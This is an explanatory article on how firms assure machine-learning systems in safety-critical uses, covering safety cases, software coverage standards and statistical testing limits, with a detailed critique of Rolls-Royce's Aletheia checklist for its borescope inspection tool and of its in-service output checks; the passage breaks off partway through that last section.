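# How safety-critical firms demonstrate that their AI systems can be trusted

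## Claims, evidence and the limits of ordinary software checks

A system is safety-critical if its failure could kill people, destroy property or damage the environment. Examples include aircraft engines, cars, cockpit equipment and many medical devices. Before anyone relies on such a product, its maker has to persuade colleagues, customers and usually a regulator that it is fit for the task. A growing number of these products contain machine learning, which is software that learns its behaviour from training data rather than following rules written by a programmer.

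Assurance is the work of using evidence to justify confidence that a system has a stated property, such as safety. Evidence here means a record that bears on a claim and that a reviewer can inspect, such as a test result or a log of faults in service. Many firms have an assurance framework, which is a fixed set of questions, activities, records and approvals required for every AI project. A framework can be as short as the 32-point checklist from the engine maker Rolls-Royce.

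The work may start with a principle such as "the system should be safe", but an engineer cannot act on it. It does not specify an error or the rate at which that error becomes unacceptable, so no test result could contradict it.

### From a principle to a signature

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) supplies what the principle lacks through a worked example of a stop-sign detector. The detector is a trained model that draws a labelled box round each sign it finds in frames from a car's video camera. The chain begins with hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, with a rating of each. If the detector misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. If it reports a sign where none exists, the car may brake unnecessarily and be hit from behind.

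To set a numerical limit on missed signs, the engineers decide how many per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They divide that by the number of signs the car will meet in the same distance to get the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. But the camera captures each sign in many frames as the car approaches, so they must also work out how many of those frames the driving software needs. The software also has to detect the sign early enough for the car to stop comfortably from its highest speed, with the worst braking they expect on a bad road.

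The result is a safety requirement, a testable statement of what the system must or must not do to keep a hazard acceptable. Here the detector must detect any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames where the sign is within 80 metres. Two other requirements limit false detections to below 1% per frame and position errors to 1.2 metres.

These figures hold only inside the system's operating domain, the stated conditions (places, weather, speeds, materials, users) that engineers design it for and that its evidence covers. The example assumes UK roads, with set ranges of rain, fog, glare and darkness, and with up to half of the sign hidden. To match these conditions, the team has to remove signs that British drivers never see from its images, which come from Germany. It also adds synthetic images of heavy rain because it has too few real ones.

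The team next translates the requirements from metres and miles into a score that model developers use, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. The score runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a detector finds more of the signs, raises fewer false alarms and places its boxes more exactly. A detector that finds the sign in nine frames out of ten and never raises a false alarm scores about 0.90, but it misses twice as many frames as the 95% requirement allows. Validation means checking that the requirements and the finished system suit the real task. Paterson and colleagues therefore ask for a justification that a model which reaches the score also satisfies the requirements behind it, which can come from expert review or simulation.

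Verification is the narrower task of checking that a system meets its stated requirements. For a trained model, the concern is generalisation, which is how well it performs on inputs that were not in its training data. Testers therefore check the finished model on verification data, which they withhold from its developers and use only for this purpose. They deliberately collect difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. In the example, they thicken the fog in the images step by step until the score falls below 0.90, at a fog level of 0.5. The curve is illustrative and does not come from a real car, but a real result would take the same form.

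Relying on that number still requires someone to judge that fog thicker than 0.5 lies outside normal operation and that artificial fog is close enough to real fog. Some risk will remain after all safety measures (the residual risk), and a signature records who accepted it. The example does not identify a signatory. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, include safety specialists and regulators among the people who must sign off such arguments.

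Traceability means keeping a record of the links from each hazard to its requirements, data, tests and results. If the firm later changes a camera, for example, an engineer can follow the links to find every result that no longer applies.

### Safety cases and how engineers draw them

Firms usually present the whole chain as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. As Habli and colleagues recount, the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. This was part of a move away from prescribed rules and towards a system in which the regulator set a goal and the operator, who knew the plant best, had to argue how it met that goal. Offshore oil and gas production followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways after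 the King's Cross fire and the Clapham rail crash of the same period. Safety cases were most recently extended to high-rise residential buildings, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. They have critics, but large parts of British industry now use them.

Developers should update a safety case throughout the system's life, from the start of development until it is retired. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make this point in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, where they say recent safety cases for general-purpose AI models rely too heavily on tests just before release. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the chance of harm, and that the absence of crashes during testing is a much smaller part of the argument. Much of the development evidence that aviation relies on is hard to produce for a trained model.

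Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of symbols. Each claim is called a "goal", and a "strategy" explains how a goal divides into smaller goals. Each branch ends in a "solution", which is an item of evidence. Context, assumptions and justifications appear beside the claims they apply to.

For the stop-sign detector, the top goal is that the detector satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment. Context symbols refer to the description of that environment and to a particular version of the architecture report. A stated assumption is that the earlier hazard analysis identified the right requirements. The argument then divides into development and deployment. The development part has separate goals for ordinary performance and for robustness to conditions such as rain and glare, and the fog result appears at the end of one of these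 branches.

Laying the case out like this lets a sceptical reviewer point to the exact symbol that looks weak, but it does not make any of the case true. A related layout uses the terms claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the argument in this layout as the rule that connects what people know or assume to the claim. For example, the fog curve supports the claim of safety only when combined with the rule that the car will not meet fog above 0.5 in normal operation.

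### How engineers check conventional software

Classical safety cases could rely on engineers having specified the software's behaviour in advance. Civil aviation has the most explicit rules for producing the evidence for such cases. Its software standard, DO-178C, grades software from level A, whose failure could be catastrophic, to level E, whose failure has no effect on safety. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the coverage method named in its title under the previous edition, DO-178B.

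Engineers first write a finite list of required behaviours and refine it into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to turn into code. Reviewers check the code against those requirements. Testers also write tests from the requirements, never from the code, because someone who starts from the code tends to assume that whatever it does is correct. Every requirement must have tests, and each test must trace back to a requirement.

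Tests based on requirements can show that software does what it is required to do, but they cannot rule out additional behavior, because a programmer may have written code that no requirement mentions and no test runs. Structural coverage addresses this problem by measuring how much of the code's structure ran during the tests. Any part that did not run needs an explanation.

Structural coverage has several grades. Statement coverage, which applies to levels A to C, requires every statement to run at least once. Hayhurst and colleagues show how weak this is with a line that divides one number by another if x is greater than 1 and y equals 0. A test with x = 2 and y = 0 runs the line, but it would also pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". Decision coverage, which applies to levels A and B, requires each decision to come out both true and false.

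Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the decision "A or B", this takes three tests: only A true, only B true, and neither true. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ, so ten conditions need at least 11 tests instead of 1,024. NASA requires 100% MC/DC for its own safety-critical software and lists car and nuclear standards with similar requirements.

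Hayhurst and colleagues write that the industry depends on coverage because no one has found an objective test measure of software quality, the statistical methods that work for physical parts do not work for software, and nobody can test every input. Engineers use coverage in place of proof they cannot get, which is reasonable as long as a program's different behaviours correspond to different pieces of its code.

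### Why these checks fail for a trained model

In a neural network that correspondence is missing. The code is a short routine that multiplies and adds numbers, layer after layer. What the network does with an image depends on its weights, which are numbers set by training and may run into the millions. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) go through the aviation standard objective by objective and find two main problems in applying it to neural networks. Nobody can trace a given weight to a given requirement, so reviewers cannot check the network line by line against its requirements. And because the code has hardly any branches, test coverage is easy to achieve and provides little information.

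In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that, for most of the networks they tested, one randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, the network's individual computing units. They also found an image on which a network for Nvidia's DAVE-2 self-driving platform correctly turned left, but on a slightly darker copy it turned right, into the guardrail. A report of how much code was run would not reveal this difference.

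One response is to measure coverage inside the network. Pei and colleagues proposed counting the share of neurons that a test set activates, and others tried to adapt MC/DC to networks. The results have been discouraging. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) points out that full MC/DC is trivial for networks with one common type of neuron and intractable for networks with another. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports a small experiment on one image classifier, with 200 test sets of 1,000 inputs each. Test sets that scored higher on an MC/DC-style measure tended to contain a smaller share of adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered to fool the network (the correlation was −0.54). Five simpler measures also showed no clear positive correlation with that share. Adversarial inputs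 are only one kind of failure, but a measure that does not rise with the share of them in a test set is a poor substitute for ordinary code coverage.

Another idea is to treat the weights as a configuration file, which DO-178C permits. The standard then requires developers to verify all behaviour that results from the file. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practical for a small table of settings but impossible for a large network.

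They do find a way to meet the standard at level D, where failures have minor consequences. If engineers count the trained model as a set of low-level requirements, the objectives that are hard to meet no longer apply, because the standard has no objectives for low-level requirements at that level. This reading of the rules is sound, but it works because level D demands less, and the network is no easier to inspect. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that developers have since shown that conventional methods can work up to level C for a few applications, such as classifying runway signs, and calls standard verification insufficient above that level. The aviation industry's standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, was still a draft in October 2026, with publication due on 31 December, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026).

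### How many clean trials a claim needs

If nobody can read the model's behaviour from its code, the obvious alternative is to run it many times and count the failures. Suppose a system fails in a share p of trials and each trial is independent of the others. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs a run so long that a system with rate p would get through it without failure at most 5% of the time:

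(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. So n is about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. Patel and Jung (2026) derive the same bound for car sensors in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* and stress that it is a minimum, since any failure increases n.

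Under the formula, showing that a failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure, which a factory camera can complete in a few weeks. Showing that it is below one in a billion flight hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 342,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, notes that designers of life-critical systems have historically aimed for failure probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ on missions of one to ten hours. If the probability is 10⁻⁹ over ten hours, a tester running ten copies of the system should expect to wait 114,155 years for one failure. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait is 114 years. A million simulated copies would reduce it to about one year, but simulated hours count only to the extent that the simulation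 produces the situations that would arise in real operation. Someone also has to determine whether each output was correct, which Butler and Finelli expect will often take longer than the run itself.

Combining several mediocre systems may not get round this, because they may fail on the same inputs. Two detectors that each miss one sign in 1,000 will both miss the same sign once in a million only if their misses are independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested the independence assumption on conventional software. Programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. The stop-sign requirement, detection in 95% of frames, raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The car gets many frames per sign, but fog that hides a sign in one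 frame will probably hide it in the next.

Counting trials also overstates the evidence when the trials are not independent. Patel and Jung studied a detector that finds cars in laser-scanner data, using two public driving datasets, nuScenes and KITTI. Consecutive labelled frames in nuScenes are half a second apart and show the same objects from nearly the same position, so each recorded sequence should count as one trial. Even a 1% limit on the failure rate requires 299 independent sequences at 95% confidence. After setting aside data for tuning, Patel and Jung had 67 nuScenes sequences and about 21 KITTI sequences left for testing, though counting frames would have made both datasets look large enough.

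The trials must also resemble real use. When Patel and Jung applied a rejection threshold set in clear weather to driving in rain, the average share of accepted detections that were wrong rose from 9% to 17%. (The rainy recordings also came from different places and traffic, so rain may not be the whole cause.) Good results on dry roads are therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform on wet ones. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that a firm's existing test cases often do not follow the pattern of real operation, and that labelling enough new ones takes a lot of time.

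The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the same 3/n formula and advises readers to ask first how thoroughly anyone looked for harm.

Finally, the system must stay the same throughout the test. Littlewood and Wright, who study software reliability at City University in London, say that when safety-critical software fails during a test, the usual practice requires engineers to find and remove the fault, then decide afresh how many failure-free trials to demand. Repairing a neural network normally means training it further, which can change its behaviour on inputs it used to handle correctly, so the earlier failure-free trials were run on a different model.

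Testing never showed that ordinary aircraft software met a one-in-a-billion failure rate either. Firms relied on requirements, review and coverage for the part of the argument that statistics could not support, and most of that evidence is missing for a trained model. Butler and Finelli saw two options for any system that needs extreme reliability: relax the requirement to a level that tests can reach, or give up measuring reliability by experiment. They found neither appealing. For a trained component, relaxing the requirement is often more practical, provided that something else in the system limits the damage when the component is wrong. The firm then has to produce evidence for that safeguard too.

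### Certified organisations and documented products

A certificate can also cover the firm rather than its products. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, concerns an organisation's AI management system: its policies, responsibilities, risk procedures and internal audits. Certification confirms that the firm has these arrangements and follows them. It gives no error rate for any product, and a certified firm could still build a poor stop-sign detector. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires documentation for each high-risk AI system. Before the system goes on the market, its provider must draw up technical documentation that lets authorities assess whether it complies with the Act, and must keep that documentation up to date. This duty does not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk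 duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date is for systems that the Act classes as high-risk by their use, and the later one is for AI in products that EU product-safety law already covers.

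## Rolls-Royce's 32-point checklist, as filled in for an engine inspection tool

Some engineering firms wrote rules for their own AI projects without waiting for the EU's requirements to take effect. Rolls-Royce, the British maker of jet engines and power systems, published its rules in December 2020 as the Aletheia Framework, a 32-point checklist. It has since published a completed copy for its Intelligent Borescope, which helps inspectors examine the turbine blades inside an engine. Outsiders can therefore compare what the firm requires with what a project team supplied.

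### An inspection problem that was also a jobs problem

According to Aviation Week's *Rolls-Royce breakthrough with AI ethics and trustworthiness*, the framework grew out of a proposal to have robots inspect critical components. The firm had to work out how it could justify giving such work to a machine. Caroline Gorski, who ran the firm's data unit, said in Rolls-Royce's press release for the framework's first version, *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2020), that the firm had to satisfy itself that AI inspection was both trustworthy and the right thing to do.

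The ethics of using the tool depended partly on how it would affect inspectors. In UNSW Business School's *Rolls-Royce's Aletheia Framework*, Lee Glazier, the assurance specialist who built the framework, says the work began with the ethics of job losses from automation. Some inspectors work in dark rooms, and Glazier argues that if a machine can do that job as well as a person, the firm is almost obliged to use it and must then look after the people whose jobs change. He says Rolls-Royce has demonstrated that machines can do the job that well, but the interview includes no test results.

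This origin explains why the framework has such an odd mixture of requirements, covering risk analysis, retraining, suppliers, personal data and export control on a single sheet.

Plenty of published guidance on AI ethics already existed, but Glazier complained that each document ran to about 100 pages and that no data scientist would read them all. Rolls-Royce's *The Aletheia Framework 2.0 FAQ* lists the main sources, which include the European Union's ethics guidelines, a draft European Parliament report on industrial policy and the Asilomar AI Principles, a short set of aims for AI research. The firm took its goals from these documents and its method from the product-safety principles it applies to jet engines. Glazier's team also wanted to require each project to produce a piece of evidence for each principle, showing that the project had put it into practice.

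Staff from ethics, data science, manufacturing engineering and human resources helped write the demands, and the firm discussed them with trade unions and works councils. It then sent the draft to outside specialists in technology, pharmaceuticals, cars, law and academia. Rolls-Royce reports that all of them said they had seen nothing as concise and practical. The FAQ does not name the specialists or reproduce their comments.

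### What changed in version 2.0

Rolls-Royce (2021) released version 2.0 on 14 December 2021, exactly a year after the first. In *Updated AI ethics toolkit publishing in December*, Gorski (2021) wrote that the original had been downloaded nearly 2,000 times and that outside criticism was helping to strengthen it. The firm had also tried it with cancer specialists and with Musiio, a start-up that uses AI to catalogue music. The main addition in version 2.0 was a spreadsheet for finding bias in a project's requirements, algorithms and data.

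The list still has 32 points, but Rolls-Royce reworded 20 of them between *The Aletheia Framework* (2020) and *The Aletheia Framework 2.0* (2021), making some more demanding. A team originally had only to state where its training data came from, but the data must now also be of good quality and representative. The team must still say where the human's part starts and ends, and must now also understand how the system affects human behaviour and mitigate any harm.

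Other points became weaker. Point 10, on hazards to people, originally required a Process Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, in which engineers list the ways each step of a process can go wrong, then rate how serious, how likely and how easy to notice each failure would be. Version 2.0 requires only "a formal risk analysis". A music start-up can manage that more easily, but an engine team can now choose a less thorough method. The firm also dropped the word "certified" from its description of the IT security expert who must approve the protection of confidential information.

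Point 29 seems to have changed by accident. In 2020 it required a certified expert to assess and approve the security of all systems. The 2021 booklet instead repeats point 28, on confidential information, so the list has 31 different demands and none specifically for cyber security. The two subjects only partly overlap, since an attacker who altered a borescope's images could endanger an aircraft without reading anything confidential. The borescope team answered point 29 by saying that all systems go through the firm's information assurance process, which fits the 2020 wording better. Point 11 of the booklet also has a "[link]" placeholder where the address of the new bias template should be.

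Version 2.0 remains the latest, and is the version offered on the framework's current web page, Rolls-Royce's *The Aletheia Framework*. According to a speaker biography from MIT Technology Review, Glazier has since developed QA4AI, an internal system for fully automated and possibly safety-critical AI. He also told UNSW Business School about five further frameworks meant to lead to certification, which the firm has not published. In Rolls-Royce's *Annual Report 2025*, the board committee responsible for safety and technology says it considered the firm's "guardrails and policies" for AI, but does not mention Aletheia.

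### How a project goes through the checklist

Glazier describes a set of "sentencing questions" that projects answer first to determine whether they have to complete the checklist. (In engine maintenance, to sentence a part is to decide whether it can stay in service.) Glazier says that only about 0.1% of all Rolls-Royce projects could have an ethical impact and so have to complete it. Most of the firm's projects involve no AI, so this percentage can't be used to work out how many AI projects the questions exempt.

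A Rolls-Royce flow chart reduces the screening to one broad question: are there concerns about social impact, accuracy and trust, or governance? The people who answer it have a good deal of power, because if they overlook a hazard at this stage, the project may never reach point 10, where they would have had to look for it.

When there are concerns, the product team divides the work and identifies who is accountable for the system's ethical impact and its production. The team then completes the checklist, along with the bias spreadsheet if the system is so complex that bias is hard to assess. The team also sets up five checks on the system's outputs, covered by points 16 to 20, which the trade site TechInformed calls the foundation of the framework. An "integrity expert" assesses and approves the system, and the checks go into service with it. The cycle starts again at the next product review.

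The checklist has three areas: social impact (points 1 to 9), accuracy and trust (10 to 21) and governance (22 to 32). Each row starts with a subject, such as bias; an ethical aim, such as keeping AI systems free from bias; and a "realisation principle", the firm's term for what the team must do about the aim. For bias, the team must state how it has made sure its training data have no unintended or unethical biases. The team records its evidence in the last column.

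As evidence, Rolls-Royce accepts written explanations, links to existing documents, code libraries and links to stored data. The evidence has to be robust enough for the person who signs off the product to judge that the system will meet the ethical aim in use. A one-sentence explanation with no supporting record can therefore count if that person accepts it.

A team may also leave points unanswered if it explains why. The FAQ says that some points will not apply to every project or at every stage, and cites Musiio, which could not afford some steps as a young company. Cost is a reasonable explanation for software that sorts songs, but it would be a poor reason to skip the risk analysis for software that inspects turbine blades, although no point on the list is compulsory.

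Much therefore depends on the reviewer, but the firm has published little about this role. The flow chart and the FAQ do not specify whether the reviewer must be independent of the project, what qualifications they need or what happens if they refuse to sign. Glazier suggests that the prospect of review itself has some effect, because teams know he will look at their work.

The checklist is also only one part of the Digital Product Integrity Passport in Rolls-Royce's management system, which the FAQ describes as a suite of assurance checks and processes. The firm was applying the passport to internal AI for supply chains and engineering design, and to customer products such as the borescope. Another part of the passport may cover something missing from a completed checklist, but the FAQ does not list the other parts.

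### The entry for the Intelligent Borescope

A borescope is a camera on a thin probe that lets an inspector see inside an engine without taking it apart. The blades of the high-pressure turbine especially need inspection. According to Rolls-Royce's *Intelligent borescope method*, they work in temperatures above 1,600°C and under centrifugal forces of more than ten tonnes. A badly damaged blade that passes inspection may fail in flight, and rejecting a sound one needlessly deprives the airline of an engine.

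Rolls-Royce's *Harnessing the power of AI to deliver more Intelligent Engine inspections* describes how the tool works. A motorised device turns the engine to bring each blade into position in turn, and a probe with a tip about the size of a pen lid captures the blade in 3D and colour. A neural network then marks features that may be irregularities, much as face-recognition software marks facial features. The operator reviews these marks, adjusts them if necessary and approves them.

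The table shows eight of the checklist's demands with the team's answers, both shortened.

| Point | What the team must do | What the team answered |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Make clear where the human's part lies, and understand and mitigate effects on human behaviour | The inspector adjusts and approves the detected features, watches during data capture and makes the final decision |
| 10 | Carry out a formal risk analysis, with emphasis on hazards to people | A risk review document exists, with risk scores and actions |
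| 14 | Make clear the improvement over a human, both forecast and actual | Processing takes over 75% less time than the manual method |
| 15 | State how the training data avoid unintended bias | The sample covers different engine life stages, operations, airlines, equipment kits and inspectors |
| 17 | Test the system continuously on data with known, approved outputs | A batch of manually processed results serves as the benchmark |
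| 20 | Ensure faultless transmission of data, with error-detecting codes where appropriate | The tool stores data in a structured format and produces a log file of results |
| 21 | State and justify how gaps in the training data affect the results | The data represent "variations across different levels"; see point 15 |
| 30 | State who is ultimately accountable and identify a business owner | The inspector reviews the features and makes the final decision |

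The answer on bias in the training data is the best of the eight. A model trained on new engines from one airline might do badly on old engines from another, and a model trained on one inspector's images might depend on how that person holds the probe. The team identified these sources of variation and collected data across them, so a reviewer can look for any that it missed, such as a rare blade coating. But the answer lacks numbers. According to point 15, a system for finding anomalies may need extra examples of them, because a random sample of blades could contain very few with serious damage, yet the team does not say how many damaged blades it had.

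That number belongs under point 21, which is about gaps in the data. The answer there mostly refers back to point 15, but a varied sample can still have too few examples of a particular defect. It could include ten airlines and contain only three examples of a dangerous type of crack.

The benchmark in point 17 is also good evidence because it is a fixed set of cases, people produced the answers without the model, and the firm can rerun it whenever the software changes. A fuller entry would state the number of cases, the score at which the firm would withdraw the tool, and how the team checked the manual results. In describing the borescope method, Rolls-Royce says that traditional inspection produces inconsistent data, so a single inspector's reading is a doubtful standard. Having two inspectors process the same batch separately would show how much they disagree.

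The risk analysis is harder to judge. It is a document with scores and actions, which is the right kind of record for point 10, but the entry names no hazard and gives no title, number or date for the document. A reviewer inside the firm could ask to see it, but an outside reader cannot tell whether the team considered the most obvious danger, that the model and the inspector both miss the same damage.

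According to the answer on the human's role, the model marks possible damage and the inspector decides what happens to the engine. The answer does not discuss human behaviour, which version 2.0 of the checklist added to this point. For some inspections, processing the data used to take an operator 90 minutes and now takes ten. An inspector checking the model's marks may look less carefully at unmarked areas, a form of over-reliance that researchers call automation bias. The firm could test for it by giving inspectors images in which the model has missed known damage and counting how often they find the damage.

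Such a test would support several of the team's answers. The team answers the points on human involvement, the hierarchy of decisions between human and AI (point 13) and accountability by saying that the inspector makes the final decision. How much protection this gives depends on how often inspectors catch the model's mistakes, and the worksheet has no figure for that.

The team's answer to point 14 covers only speed, although a reader would expect it to cover whether the tool inspects engines as well as a person does. The web page that the team cites as evidence applies the 75% saving to the time needed to inspect an engine. The fall from 90 minutes to ten is in processing time, a cut of about 89%. The page also gives a potential saving of up to £100 million in inspection costs over five years, but it does not give the share of damaged blades the tool finds, the accuracy of its measurements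 or a comparison with an unaided inspector. The team could give the same answer for a tool that worked four times as fast but missed twice as much damage. The later description of the method credits the algorithms with "exceptional precision", again without a figure.

The team probably has the missing figures, because under point 18, which requires an independent check, it lists tests of accuracy, performance on data not used in training, repeatability and reproducibility. It gives no results for these tests. By the rule of three, to show with 95% confidence that the tool misses fewer than 1% of damaged blades, the team would need to test it on about 300 damaged blades from many different engines without a single miss, and it could report the result on one line of the worksheet.

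For data transmission, point 20 suggests a cyclic redundancy check, a short code calculated from the data that lets the receiving computer detect most accidental changes. The team instead describes a log file, which would not show that an image had reached Rolls-Royce's servers intact. However, the log records which points the model detected automatically and which the inspector adjusted by hand, so the firm could use it to work out how often inspectors correct the model. That rate would be better evidence for point 14 than the time saved.

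The most serious mismatch is in accountability. Point 30 requires a business owner, someone in the firm who answers for the results, but the team names no one and describes the inspector's job instead. An inspector can correct one engine's results but cannot retrain the model, warn other airlines or withdraw the app. If the model consistently missed one type of damage, inspectors might never notice the pattern, because each would see only a few engines. Someone at Rolls-Royce needs both the fleet-wide data and the authority to act on them. The firm may have removed a name before publication, but then the entry should say so, since the FAQ tells teams to explain omissions.

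The published worksheet skips point 8, which requires frequent discussion with everyone affected, particularly employees and their representatives. The omission is awkward because the framework began with worries about jobs. Rolls-Royce partly addresses this under point 4, where it says that the new method still needs two operators, so staffing does not change, and that it has told "wider groups" about the method. The worksheet also has no reviewer's name, signature or date, so it does not show that anyone approved the answers.

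### The argument over short checklists

The first argument for a short checklist is that people will use it. Glazier recalls that colleagues initially reacted with dismay at yet another piece of governance. A single page preceded by screening questions was easier to accept than a manual. There is also a version for cancer care, and the Institute for Ethical AI in Education, a British body, adapted the framework for its own field. This shows that people find the format convenient, but not that it makes AI systems safer. Neither the interview nor the FAQ describes a project that the checklist stopped or changed.

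The borescope worksheet is better evidence for brevity than the download figures are. Each answer is next to its demand, so a reader can see within minutes that the worksheet lacks an accuracy figure and a named owner. Those gaps could easily go unnoticed in a 200-page technical file. A completed checklist also gives the firm a record of what the team considered, which investigators will want after an accident. Even a weak answer is useful to them because it shows how far the team's checks went.

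Involving the unions also helps. According to Glazier, younger employees liked the attention to ethics and older ones were reassured by the unions' participation. Engineers rarely include job changes in a hazard analysis, but inspectors who expect a tool to replace them have little reason to report its faults candidly. Version 2.0 weakened this protection slightly. Under the first version, teams had to involve employee representatives early on when analysing job changes. Under the second, they can consult employees "or their representatives", so a team can now bypass the union.

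The main objection is that the checklist has no pass mark. A team must make the improvement over a human clear, but the checklist does not specify how large the improvement must be or even what to measure. The borescope team could therefore answer a question about quality with a figure for speed. The firm says in the FAQ that the framework is independent of context and that the reviewer decides whether the evidence is robust enough. No single error limit could suit both turbine blades and pop songs, but the form could require each team to write down its own limit before testing begins, as the engineers in the stop-sign example do. This would take only one more column and would give the reviewer something to compare the results with.

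A related weakness is that the checklist does not tie its points to one top claim, as a safety case would. For the borescope, that claim might be that the tool does not increase the chance of a damaged blade staying in service. A team can therefore complete all 32 rows without explaining how the answers together show that the inspection is safe.

The framework also covers only an algorithm's inputs and outputs. Rolls-Royce says it doesn't examine the algorithm itself because algorithms are complex, commercially sensitive and always changing. This is sensible for a neural network, whose weights a reviewer cannot read, but it makes test results on the outputs more important, and the borescope entry leaves them out. Rolls-Royce also acknowledges in the FAQ that if a system starts to fail its checks, the framework will show that something has gone wrong but not what.

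Rolls-Royce's FAQ openly says that the framework "assumes positive intent" and some awareness of safety, and that a superficial assessment will have little value. That assumption has some support inside the firm. *Our AI ethics breakthrough stems from our strong safety culture* describes habits of caution, open challenge and learning from experience, which an engine maker needs in any case. Other organisations can download the checklist without having these habits. Even at Rolls-Royce, good faith may not be enough. A team under pressure to deliver can sincerely believe in its product and still report the 75% saving because that is the best number it has.

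It therefore matters that the project team writes the answers and the firm's own reviewer approves them. The outside peer review described in the FAQ was of the blank framework, so it did not check what a team later writes in it. According to the current web page, the evidence can be used with approvers, stakeholders or auditors, which allows for an outside check but does not require one. The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) looks at how to build a trustworthy market for independent assessors.

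Rolls-Royce's statements differ on how much assurance a completed checklist gives. In the foreword to the booklet, Warren East, then chief executive, wrote that organisations that follow its checks "can be sure" that their AI project is fair, trustworthy and ethical. On its web page, the company says only that the framework can help to reassure people that an organisation has fully considered the ethics, and the page's disclaimer gives no guarantee that the guide is fit for any purpose. The borescope entry supports the more modest description. It shows that a team thought about most of the right questions and collected some relevant data, but an airline could not tell from it how often the tool misses a damaged blade.

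## Rolls-Royce's five checks on the outputs of engine-monitoring AI

The borescope team's completed checklist included no error rate, but the five checks in points 16 to 20 keep running once a system is in service. Glazier explained them in a 2024 talk about the software that analyses data from Rolls-Royce engines in flight. Some of that analysis determines how long a part may stay in an engine, so an unnoticed error could destroy an aircraft.

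### Watching engines and counting the life of parts

About 3,000 Rolls-Royce engines are in the air at any moment, sending sensor readings to the ground by satellite or VHF radio. According to Rolls-Royce's *Ethical AI in operational practice* (2020), it takes three minutes to collect the data, analyse them and pass any findings to an engineer. Swallow (2025), the firm's head of data services, says in *Rolls-Royce uses engine performance data to improve service* that the firm has traditionally received roughly 150 measurements, taken five or ten times a flight. Some airlines now also share recordings that can contain thousands of measurements per second.

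Rolls-Royce uses 155 older algorithms to assess each engine from its first day. Engineers can also plot one measurement against another to look for odd patterns, but they cannot do this for every sensor at once. Rolls-Royce therefore added a machine-learning model that works across 26 dimensions. According to TechInformed's report on Glazier's talk, the model learns from the engineers and the older algorithms what a good engine looks like over its first flights. It then flags anything unusual to an engineer, who decides whether the airline needs to act, for example by changing a fuel filter.

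This monitoring is not safety-critical, because engines are thoroughly inspected before they fly whether or not the model flags anything. Deciding when to replace a part is safety-critical, because some rotating parts have a fixed life and may break apart if left in too long. Traditionally, each flight counts as one cycle, and the part is replaced after a set number of cycles. The manufacturer does not know how an airline will fly, so it has to set that number for harsh conditions.

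Rolls-Royce's alternative, Direct Accumulation Count, uses data from every flight to calculate how much of a part's life that flight used. Albini and Santaniemi explain in *Increasing engine on wing time at Neos Air* (2022) that a typical flight uses only a fraction of a cycle. If a part has a limit of 10,000 cycles and each flight uses 0.8 of a cycle, the part can make 12,500 flights instead of 10,000.

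Counting flights can also be unsafe. The US Department of Transportation published an order to recalculate part lives on some Rolls-Royce RB211 engines after a review found that operators had flown certain engines harder than was assumed when the life limits were set. Calculating part lives from real flights would account for this harder use, provided the calculation is correct.

It is unclear how much of this calculation is AI. TechInformed describes the stress-based method as AI modelling, but neither Swallow nor Albini and Santaniemi use that term for Direct Accumulation Count, which may be a conventional engineering calculation. The distinction matters because regulators have approved the count.

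### What each check catches and misses

Point 16 of the checklist is a sense check, which compares the system's outputs with the range that engineers would expect. It would catch a part-life calculation that recorded 40 cycles for a short flight, or minus three, but it would miss a plausible error. If each flight truly uses 0.8 of a cycle and the system records 0.6, every entry looks normal, but after 5,000 flights the record is 1,000 cycles too low. The range is also hard to set for the anomaly detector, because its most useful outputs are rare, and a narrow range could reject a correct warning about a fault nobody has seen before.

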